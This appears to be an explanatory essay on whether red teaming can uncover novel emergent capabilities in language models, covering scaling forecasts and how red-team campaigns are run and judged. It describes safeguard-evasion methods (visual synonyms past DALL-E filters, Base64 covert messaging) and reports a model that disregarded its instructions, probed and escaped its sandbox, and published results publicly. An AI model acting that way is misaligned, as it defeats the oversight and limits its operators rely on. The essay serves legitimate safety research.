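# Whether red teaming can find novel emergent capabilities in advanced AI systems

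## What red teaming is and what counts as a novel emergent capability

Red teaming is structured, adversarial testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system reveal harmful abilities, harmful behaviour or weaknesses. Companies that build large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, code and other output) red team them before release and often afterwards. One reason is that a model's abilities come out of training and are not written in by hand. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers learn what a system can do only by testing it, and that sometimes even testing does not tell them.

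Red teaming goes back to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the United States military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the name for teams that an organisation uses to break into its own networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

### Red teaming, benchmarks and trials with people

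Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, report that participants at a workshop for the UK government found the AI community using the term "red teaming" loosely. Still, the definitions that developers have published agree on the core. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, quote a similar definition from a 2023 US executive order and add four goals for red teamers: to discover novel risks, stress-test safeguards, supply specialist knowledge, and give a judgement independent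 of the company.

Only the discovery of novel risks bears directly on unexpected abilities, and it is easy to confuse with stress-testing safeguards. For example, OpenAI's testers found that certain visual synonyms got sexually explicit requests past the safeguards of DALL-E, its image generator. This exposed a weakness in the safeguards, which OpenAI had added because it already knew the system could draw such pictures. Much of what people call red teaming is of this sort, and a long list of successful attacks may contain no new ability.

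Red teaming exercises vary widely in how open their search is. Microsoft's work on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, included both an open search and a more directed one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft first gave more than 20 of its specialists the raw model, without any Microsoft safeguards, and asked them to find as many risks and failures as they could. Later, more than 50 specialists tested Bing Chat, the product Microsoft had built on the model, in weekly sprints. They started from the first group's list of risks but still found new ones. Anthropic's 2023 work on biological weapons was narrower from the start. Before spending more than 150 hours probing, experts defined the threats of interest, the barriers that stop people from causing harm, and the tasks that would show whether a model lowers those barriers. Google DeepMind automated the search. One language model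 wrote roughly 500,000 questions for another, and a scoring program picked out the ones that drew offensive replies. The search therefore found only the kinds of offensive replies that the scorer could already detect.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* lists benchmarks and controlled trials alongside red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, so anyone can rerun it and compare models over time. A controlled trial estimates how much a model helps people by comparing a group that works with it to a group that works without it. In biology, for instance, researchers might give one group the model and the other only web search, then ask both to carry out steps of a protocol for making a pathogen. Red teaming, as the taxonomy describes it, takes place in an adversarial setting where testers can react to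 what the model has just done. It has no fixed tasks or control group. The freedom to react is the main reason to expect surprises from red teaming rather than from a benchmark, whose designers had to think of every item in advance.

Red teaming is open-ended, which makes it a poor way to measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction between static evaluations for known risks and adversarial auditing as a stress test. According to a Ukrainian news report on that post, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, what the audits find depends on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and does not show how often a problem occurs in real use. Developers therefore tend to turn red teamers' discoveries into benchmarks. Ahmad and colleagues describe a case in which red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64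 (a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols). OpenAI then built evaluations of whether one copy of a model could pass another a disguised message, but by that time the encoding ability was already known.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do under some achievable conditions, even if it usually doesn't. A propensity is how often it does something under given conditions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate. Such a model is less likely to succeed when someone asks it to persuade people, and a tester who looks only at the result will wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill.

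The same authors give the distinction a mathematical form. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never hurts. Propensities do not work like that, since one can have too much of a tendency as well as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves. Up to a scaling factor,

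P(success) = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while it lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Take a model with a fondness for red that must choose the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight fondness is enough to spoil the choice; if the blue one holds $200, the model can be a good deal fonder of red and still choose correctly. Let u go to infinity and the formula turns back into the ordinary curve for capability. In their experiments, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

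When a model fails a red-teaming task, it may lack the capability, or it may have the capability but not tend to use it. Testers also can't infer a model's capabilities from its propensities, or the reverse. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that a model's general capability was largely independent of its tendency to behave unsafely under pressure. This matters because much of the measured evidence on red teaming is about propensities. Reliably catching a model flattering its users is evidence that a team can find tendencies, but it would take a further argument to show that the team can find hidden skills.

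Some cases are hard to classify as either a capability or a propensity. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that had instructions to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. It followed a different set of instructions instead, spent an hour looking for a vulnerability in its sandbox (the closed-off environment in which it ran), found one, and published the results on a public site. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI attributes the difference largely to persistence, which sounds like a propensity, but the model also achieved a working escape that its predecessors had not. The earlier models might have managed it with enough prodding, but the fact that they gave up doesn't show whether they could.

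Definitions of a capability also differ in how reliable it must be. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a philosophical account from Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a statistical version, in which the average score over a range of questions and prompts must stay significantly above a baseline and survive small changes of wording. Both definitions make sense for comparing models but are too strict for safety. A model that writes a working piece of attack software once in a thousand attempts is unreliable and has an average score close to zero, but an attacker who can check the results automatically needs only one success. The looser definition, something the system can do under some achievable conditions, includes such cases.

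### Three ways for an ability to be new

An emergent capability, in the sense that matters here, is one that smaller or earlier models lack and larger or later ones have, and that their measured performance had not led people to expect. Both halves count. Anthropic's biology testers saw indications that models became more capable as they grew, but steady improvement along a line that everyone is already watching is growth, and no surprise. (Researchers also dispute whether sudden jumps are real or an effect of how they score the tests.)

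A latent capability is one that an existing model already has but no test has yet shown. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes abilities that prompting or steering can bring out from abilities that are absent and need further training. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a model that has never shown an ability looks the same in both cases. GPT-4's skill with Base64 could have been emergent or latent in this sense. Finding out would require testing its predecessors with the same prompts and as much effort as the testers spent on GPT-4.

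Some abilities appear only when a model is combined with tools or other models. A language model that is poor at long arithmetic becomes good at it once it can write and run code, so the ability belongs to the model and the tool together. Ahmad and colleagues list this as an area to test, asking where browsing, running code or chaining the model to other systems adds to its base capabilities in risky ways. Anthropic's team likewise believed that tools could improve its models' capabilities in biology. The same applies to several models working together, as when one proposes a plan and another finds the fault in it.

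The kind of capability determines when it can be found. It makes sense to search for emergent capabilities each time a developer trains a new model. Someone may discover a latent capability years after release by thinking of a better prompt. A capability that depends on tools can appear when an outside programmer connects the model to new software, even though the model hasn't changed and no one at the developer knows about it. Testing before release can find this last kind only if the testers first build a similar combination of model and software.

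### A weak question and a strong one

The question "Can red teaming find novel emergent capabilities?" can mean whether it can find some unexpected capabilities (the weak version) or whether it can show that none remain (the strong version). The two versions need very different evidence.

A single good case is enough to settle the weak question of whether red teaming ever finds a novel emergent capability, and there are a few candidates. One is GPT-4's Base64 case. Another is GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that converses in speech. Red teamers found that it sometimes unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Strictly, that is a behaviour, but it evidently requires the capability to copy a voice from a short conversation. Both cases come from the developer's own account, and neither includes a count of what the same testers missed, so they support the claim that red teaming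 sometimes finds such capabilities but can't be used to estimate how often.

The strong question is about whatever the testers did not see. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure, in which evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safer stand-ins for the dangerous ones), try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds. If it fails, they treat it as safe to deploy. That inference holds only if the list was complete, a model that fails the proxy task must also fail the real one, and the evaluators drew out the model's full capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the inference for human misuse, because testers then have to match only what human attackers could think of. They see no way to justify it at present for a system acting on its own, since it may find routes to harm that people do not. That seems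 right, and it is the most serious problem for the strong claim. Developers do not make the strong claim either. OpenAI brought in 41 outside experts for GPT-4, and the Frontier Model Forum states in its account of the exercise that it was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

Hicks and colleagues record the workshop's view that identifying unknown risks is a key limitation of red teaming, while Ahmad and colleagues put the discovery of novel risks first among its uses. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a method can occasionally find a surprise and still be poor at surveying unknown risks. Some disagreement remains about how much the occasional surprise is worth.

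### The four conditions for a discovery

Four conditions must hold for red teamers to discover a capability. The capability must fall within what they test. They must elicit it with suitable prompts, tools or further training. The model must then show it in the runs they make. If a model manages a difficult attack once in a thousand attempts, a team that runs it a hundred times will probably miss it. Finally, someone must recognise the capability, which is hard when the output is something like a page of chemistry that only a specialist can judge.

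Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions about threats, proxies and elicitation cover the first half of this chain. The chain also includes sampling and recognition, because a model can have an ability, and even show it, without anyone noticing.

Since each step presupposes the ones before it, the chance of a discovery is a product of conditional chances:

P(discovery) = P(in scope) × P(shown, if in scope) × P(sampled, if shown) × P(recognised, if sampled).

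"Shown" here means that the testers have set up conditions under which the model will display the ability at least some of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the four chances are 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Nobody has measured the real values. The product is about 0.30, so the team misses the capability about seven times in ten, even though each step succeeds more often than not. Improving the weakest step usually helps most. Raising the chance of drawing the ability out from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift the total to about 0.45, while perfect sampling would lift it only to about 0.34.

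The same invented figures show how much the answers to the weak and strong questions can differ. If a model had ten unexpected capabilities, each with an independent 0.30 chance of discovery, the team would find at least one about 97% of the time and all ten about six times in a million. Real chances are surely not independent, since a team without a chemist will miss every chemical surprise together. Finding all ten and finding none are therefore both more likely than this calculation suggests. Finding none is also hard to interpret, because a failure at any of the four steps produces the same report as testing a model with no unexpected capabilities.

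## Whether new capabilities can be foreseen as models grow

Tests cover only the capabilities that testers think to include, and testers design them from what earlier models could do. Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, with no trace in smaller ones, so the tests for a new model are likely to leave out the abilities that are new in it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry about red teaming in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. AI models often succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict, and when a failure appears only in rare or critical situations, it is often unclear how to look for it.

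The strength of this argument depends on how abruptly abilities really emerge, whether anyone can forecast them, and whether testers look only where earlier models succeeded.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Developers can predict a larger language model's loss very well. Loss measures how badly a model guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word), which it learns to do during pretraining, the long first phase of training. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Particular abilities improve less smoothly. No version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters could add three-digit numbers correctly even 1% of the time, but the 13-billion-parameter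 version managed 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing gives a score of 25%, and every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance to predicting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day. A single task is a tiny part of what a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly as models grow, while average performance across everything changes slowly.

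A few months later Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, coined the term "emergent abilities" for such cases. Their examples, drawn from five families of models, include unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. In each, performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. Their full list has 137 abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

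Some entries on the list are techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This beat ordinary prompting only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more. A red team that got nothing from a technique on one model therefore can't assume that it will be useless on a larger one.

Wei and colleagues also describe a wrong forecast by GPT-3's developers. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a model of a different design. Google later scaled PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and the larger model scored above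 chance without the proposed redesign.

But all of these jumps turned up on tests that already existed. Researchers can draw a curve that runs flat and then rises only if they also tested the models on the flat part. Wei and colleagues list the dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, on which the largest models still scored at chance, and call them prime candidates for future emergence. So testers also use tests that earlier models failed. If they rerun these tests on new models, they will detect an ability when a model first passes, however abruptly it appeared. But an abrupt jump gives no warning, so the developer learns of the ability only once a model already has it, and has less time to build safeguards or bring in specialists.

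### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that a task has an answer of L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that the answer counts only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent,

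P(whole answer right) = p^L.

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

As a model improves, its count of wrong tokens falls steadily, from four to two to one, while its count of perfect answers barely changes and then jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in a real answer are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

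Small tests make the leap look even sharper. A model with a 1.2% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 50-question test more than half the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions for the GPT-3 family, every model they tested scored above chance. A forecasting method called PassUntil measures such small success rates by sampling a model until it succeeds. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), this method makes the chance of solving each question predictable from small models.

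Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family. The sudden jumps in performance disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of fully correct answers. On the BIG-Bench benchmark, researchers had reported emergent abilities under only 4 of 39 preferred metrics, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Schaeffer's team also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes Schaeffer as saying there is no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts.

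This is good evidence that many of the famous cases involved steady underlying progress. It is much weaker as reassurance about safety, because harm often depends on an all-or-nothing outcome. An attack program with one wrong instruction in twenty may fail to run, so an attacker gains little when the model goes from four errors to two but a great deal when it goes from one to none. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same reply in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, arguing that the measure people care about in many practical and policy settings is itself discontinuous.

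A smoother score helps with forecasting only if researchers choose it in advance and know how it converts into success. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved while accuracy was still at chance, but they could not tell from this how large a model would have to be for accuracy to rise.

Choosing the finer score is also difficult. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) gives the example of scoring answers to 10 + 11 by how far each digit is, on average, from the correct one. The answers 31 and 22 get the same score, although 31 is ten away from the correct answer, 21, and 22 is only one away. Partial credit of this kind may rise smoothly without measuring progress in addition.

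Some jumps also remain under a continuous metric. Snell and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer and still saw performance on MMLU and a common-sense test stay flat and then rise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models trained on addition from different random starting points. Their results still fell into separate clusters under a continuous score, with some runs acquiring the ability and others not. If large models behave in the same way, a forecast for a given size can at best give the probability that a model will acquire an ability, and a developer who trains one large model sees only one of the possible outcomes. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), seems right to conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them.

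### Thresholds in training loss

A model's loss might be a better guide than its size to when an ability will appear. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pretrained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

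On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and the school mathematics test GSM8K in English and in Chinese), performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues suspect that these four are simply harder.

Du and colleagues checked the result against the mirage objection by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct answer also began to rise at the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, was already improving before that. They reply that a better Brier score does not always mean progress on the task, and a small calculation supports this. A model that always puts full confidence in one of four options, and is right a quarter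 of the time, has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns only to spread its confidence evenly, the score falls to 0.75, although the model is no better at picking the right answer.

A threshold can be identified only after some model has crossed it. The flat part of the MMLU curve gives no sign that the curve will bend at a loss of 2.2, and Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict all the abilities of models with lower loss. The figure is also specific to the text, tokens and architecture they used. Snell and colleagues compared two generations of an open model family, OpenLLaMA, that differed only in their training text. The second generation began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, with loss measured on a common set of text. Developers commonly change the data between generations, and when they do, they can't reuse the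 old threshold.

### Forecasting by fine-tuning smaller models

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict the point at which performance on a task starts to rise, using only models that are still below it. Their method relies on the observation that fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker ones.

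They begin by describing performance on a task as flat down to some loss E and rising in a straight line below it:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A sets how fast performance rises once L drops below E. They then take a series of snapshots of a small model from different moments in its training and fine-tune each one on different amounts of task data, D. Each amount gives a different bend. They fit a curve to how the bend moves,

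E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

and follow it back to the handful of examples that a user would put in an ordinary prompt. The value of E at that point is the forecast of the loss at which a model will begin to show the ability without fine-tuning.

To test the method, they fitted the curve using only OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or near chance, and compared the forecasts with the actual results of the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. The forecasts fell within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. They then withheld the later snapshots to see how early the method worked. On MMLU it succeeded using models trained with up to 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability, and on GSM8K with up to 3.9 times less. The figures were only 1.9 for a common-sense test and 2.3 for a grammar test. One of the GSM8K forecasts failed even though both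 an earlier and a later one succeeded, so early forecasts are not perfectly dependable.

A forecast that reaches only four times the training computation of existing models gives little warning. By the figures that Wei and colleagues list, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used about 13 times as much training computation as the 13-billion-parameter version, and accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between the two. Forecasting is far easier once smaller models have begun to improve at a task. Snell and colleagues compare their factor of four with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on such tasks.

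They also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems that every version of Meta's Llama 2 failed almost completely. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so nobody can check the forecast.

No one has yet explained why fine-tuning moves the bend in the performance curve. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway, or it may bring out an ability the small model already has. If the second explanation is right, some abilities that look emergent are latent, and a red team with permission to fine-tune could find them one model generation early without fitting any curve.

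### Forecasting from scores on other benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, build on the fact that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to three numbers, which together captured about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% alone. The other two gave more weight to reasoning and programming respectively.

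Next they take a target task and fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of weaker models:

accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α).

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three ability numbers, the βs are the weights the task gives each, and σ is the same function as in the formula for capability and propensity. Putting a stronger model's three numbers into the fitted curve gives a forecast of its accuracy. Within a model family, the first number rises in step with the logarithm of training computation, so a developer can also estimate roughly how much larger a model would have to be to reach a given accuracy.

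For tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, Ruan and colleagues normally fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then tested them on 30 larger models. The curves were smooth, and the forecasts were much better than those based on training computation alone. Ruan and colleagues point out that a steep but smooth curve will look like a jump if it is drawn from only five models spread over a huge range of sizes. They published their curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released since. The forecasts remained accurate, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B. The approach also worked for agents, programs in which a model takes many actions in a row. It predicted GPT-4's performance on two agent benchmarks from clearly weaker models.

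These results are impressive, but the forecasting problem was easier than the one Snell and colleagues studied. Some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance on the target tasks, so the ability was already detectable. The forecast for a stronger model also uses that model's own scores on the standard tests, so someone must first train the model and run those tests, or else forecast the scores too and accept a second source of error. The method works best for predicting what a finished model can probably do on a test nobody has run on it yet. That helps a red team decide where to spend its time, but it gives less warning than the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B suggests.

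### How forecasts have fared since 2025

Later tests have given less support to the idea that performance follows a single predictable curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance had a linear relationship with pretraining loss, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely.

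In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), an S-shaped curve fitted to the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on a benchmark where it scored 12%. Such a large error is not very surprising, because a curve with two adjustable parameters will pass through almost any two points. The paper's remedy is to give models part of the answer, so that small models that would otherwise fail score something. Researchers can then fit one curve to both model size and the amount of help, and use it to forecast the score with no help. In many cases this recovered the trend where ordinary scores could not. Like fine-tuning, this method can reveal signs of an ability that weak models can't yet show unaided.

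The benchmark method also suffers from sparse data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a table of models and benchmarks that is missing 76.7% of its scores, and some benchmarks have results for as few as two models. Fitting a separate curve for each benchmark, as Ruan and colleagues do, then often means estimating more parameters than there are models with scores. A new test of a dangerous ability is also likely to have very few scores. The paper proposes estimating each missing score from the model's other available scores instead, but it recommends Ruan and colleagues' method for predicting a stronger model's performance from weaker models alone.

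The data may also make forecasts look more reliable than they are. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training on the target tasks made performance look more predictable. This training also makes it harder to compare older and newer models.

The most important case for red teaming is a change in how developers train models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests methods for predicting the capabilities of new models six months ahead. One of them, pairwise judging, compares a new model's work with that of reference models whose abilities researchers have already measured. It worked well for open models that were stronger than any of the references. But it underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which were trained differently from the reference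 models and were much better at mathematics. This kind of error is dangerous because the new models could do more than predicted. Snell and colleagues had warned that their own curves might not apply to models trained in new ways.

Forecasts can also raise false alarms. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies 466 training runs of small models that "grok", meaning that they go suddenly from memorising examples to solving new ones. Its protocol counts an early warning as a success only if the rate of false alarms stays below a set limit. To measure that rate, the researchers included runs in which they had blocked the capability from appearing. Warnings that relied on a single signal went off in these runs too. Adding information about the context reduced false alarms, but this calibration stopped working when the researchers changed the training in ways that moved the jump earlier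 or later. These models are far simpler than the systems that companies release, and expecting the problem to get easier with size would be optimistic.

### Why the task needs a name first

Both methods start from a task that somebody has already named, so neither produces a list of abilities to worry about. Snell and colleagues need examples to fine-tune on, often at least a few hundred, and a way to score the answers. Ruan and colleagues need the scores of a range of weaker models on the task. A developer can use the three ability numbers to predict that the next model will be better at reasoning in general, but can forecast how well it will, say, find flaws in a particular kind of software only after someone has written a test for that and run it on earlier models.

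The requirement is a problem for dangerous abilities. Good examples of how to build a weapon are scarce, collecting more of them is itself a risk, and fine-tuning on them produces a model that someone has to guard. Snell and colleagues think that fine-tuning may be less effective for abilities that combine many skills, such as carrying out a long project as an agent. For these, the bend may barely move, and there may be little to extrapolate.

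Writing more tests helps, and BIG-Bench shows that a crowd can write hundreds. But Wei and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the full range of tasks that existing models can do when prompted. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to try the right input. As an example, they asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They consider this use wrong in itself, and people did not typically use such models for it, so someone had to think of the test without any scaling curve pointing to it.

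An open-ended search can find capabilities that forecasters don't yet know to look for. If a red teamer notices a current model doing something odd, even once and badly, others can fine-tune models on that task and use the results to predict how well the next model will do it. If OpenAI's testers had found a weak version of the Base64 skill in a model before GPT-4, forecasters could have tried to estimate when a model would have the skill reliably.

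## How red teams choose what to test and recognise what they find

Before testing begins, the organisers of a red teaming campaign decide which risks to focus on, whom to invite and which version of the model to give them. Afterwards, someone decides which results matter. A capability that nobody has listed can be missed at any of these steps, and only a few of them offer a chance to discover it.

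### The steps of a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs a campaign with outside experts. The campaign begins with a threat model, a structured account of who might cause what harm with the system. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities based on early test results, the areas where they expect the new model to have improved, past trouble with content policies, and how people will probably use the product. Ideally, each area to be tested comes with a hypothesis about what the risk is, who or what would cause it, and whom it would harm.

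This is the least promising step for finding an unlisted capability, because the staff work mostly from what they already expect or have already seen. OpenAI's list of areas is broad, including law, medicine, elections and the use of tools, and many of its questions are open, such as what a model can currently do in the natural sciences. A chemist who starts from that question may find something nobody predicted. But if a capability falls outside all the areas, no one is assigned to look for it. CSET (2025), a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, made a similar point after a workshop on AI testing. The organisers choose the team and the scenarios it tests based on their predictions about a model's effects, so the team also misses what the organisers fail to predict.

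The developer then chooses testers according to these priorities. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Outside testers can also add areas of their own, which gives the first real chance to test for something the developer did not list. How much they add depends on how different they are from the staff who invited them.

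What a red team can find also depends on which version of the model it can access. Ahmad and colleagues recommend an early version without safeguards for open-ended discovery, since refusals can't hide its capabilities. But that version may not yet have gone through post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, so it may not show everything the finished model can do. Later versions have the extra skills but also the refusals. The released product also has its tools attached, but by then the public can already use it. A team looking for unexpected capabilities would want a version with full post-training and no refusals, but OpenAI's list has no separate entry for one.

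Time is short in any campaign that relies on experts, and Ahmad and colleagues list expense as one of the method's main limitations. The model also keeps changing, so a result from one version may not hold for the next. Testers who have a few days and a list of priorities will probably spend most of their time on those priorities.

Testers are most likely to find an unlisted capability by probing. For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives them open-ended instructions. A chat window also encourages exploration, while a data-labelling tool steers people towards set tasks. Some of OpenAI's interfaces show several answers to the same prompt side by side, which makes rare abilities easier to spot. If a skill appears in 5% of answers, a tester who sees four answers has about a 19% chance of seeing it at least once.

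Finally, testers write up what they found, usually in a fixed format with the prompt, the response, a category and a level of risk. OpenAI's staff then work out which findings fall under an existing policy and whether they violate it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Through this process, unexpected findings can feed into the company's safety work. For example, after testers found GPT-4o imitating users' voices, OpenAI built safeguards and a test for any departure from the preset voices.

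The route works less well for a capability that looks harmless. Decoding Base64 breaks no rule, so a tester filling in a form might reasonably rate it low risk or leave it out. It became important only because someone at OpenAI asked what else a model could do with it.

### How far reviewers agree

An early campaign at Anthropic shows how these steps work when the testers are not experts. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) in the United States. The workers chose their own topics and tried to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and by their ratings about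 35% of the attacks succeeded.

The number of attacks makes the search look broader than it was. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them. Anthropic paid workers per set of conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template that asked for insulting words. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that targeted the models' ability to write code, although the models were trained partly on Python programs. The instructions didn't mention code because the researchers wanted to leave room for creativity. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found a class of role-play attacks that is missing from the published data.

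Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 attacks on the same scale as the attackers. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the reviewers and the original attacker, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If reviewers call half of all attacks successful, for example, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.55 means that they agree about 78% of the time.

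Researchers have since automated much of the judging without agreeing on what the software should detect. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers also ran eight automatic evaluators on the same set of outputs from two models. The success rate of one attack ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One evaluator rated the first model as more vulnerable and another the second, while one of the researchers, labelling by hand, found little difference between the models.

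The evaluators disagreed about most of the responses that the researcher had labelled as successes, which is more worrying than the overall amount of disagreement. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 labelled responses, but 918 of those were failures. The other 112 responses included 39 of the 48 successes. The labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues don't treat them as the truth.

Disagreement is most harmful when the behaviour is unfamiliar, partly because reviewers can't check what they don't understand. Wan and colleagues give the example of an annotator who can program and so can tell whether code would work, but who may accept an invented claim about a country they know nothing about. Ganguli and colleagues similarly doubted whether crowdworkers could judge instructions for making drugs or bombs. Ahmad and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because judging a more capable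 model's output takes more knowledge.

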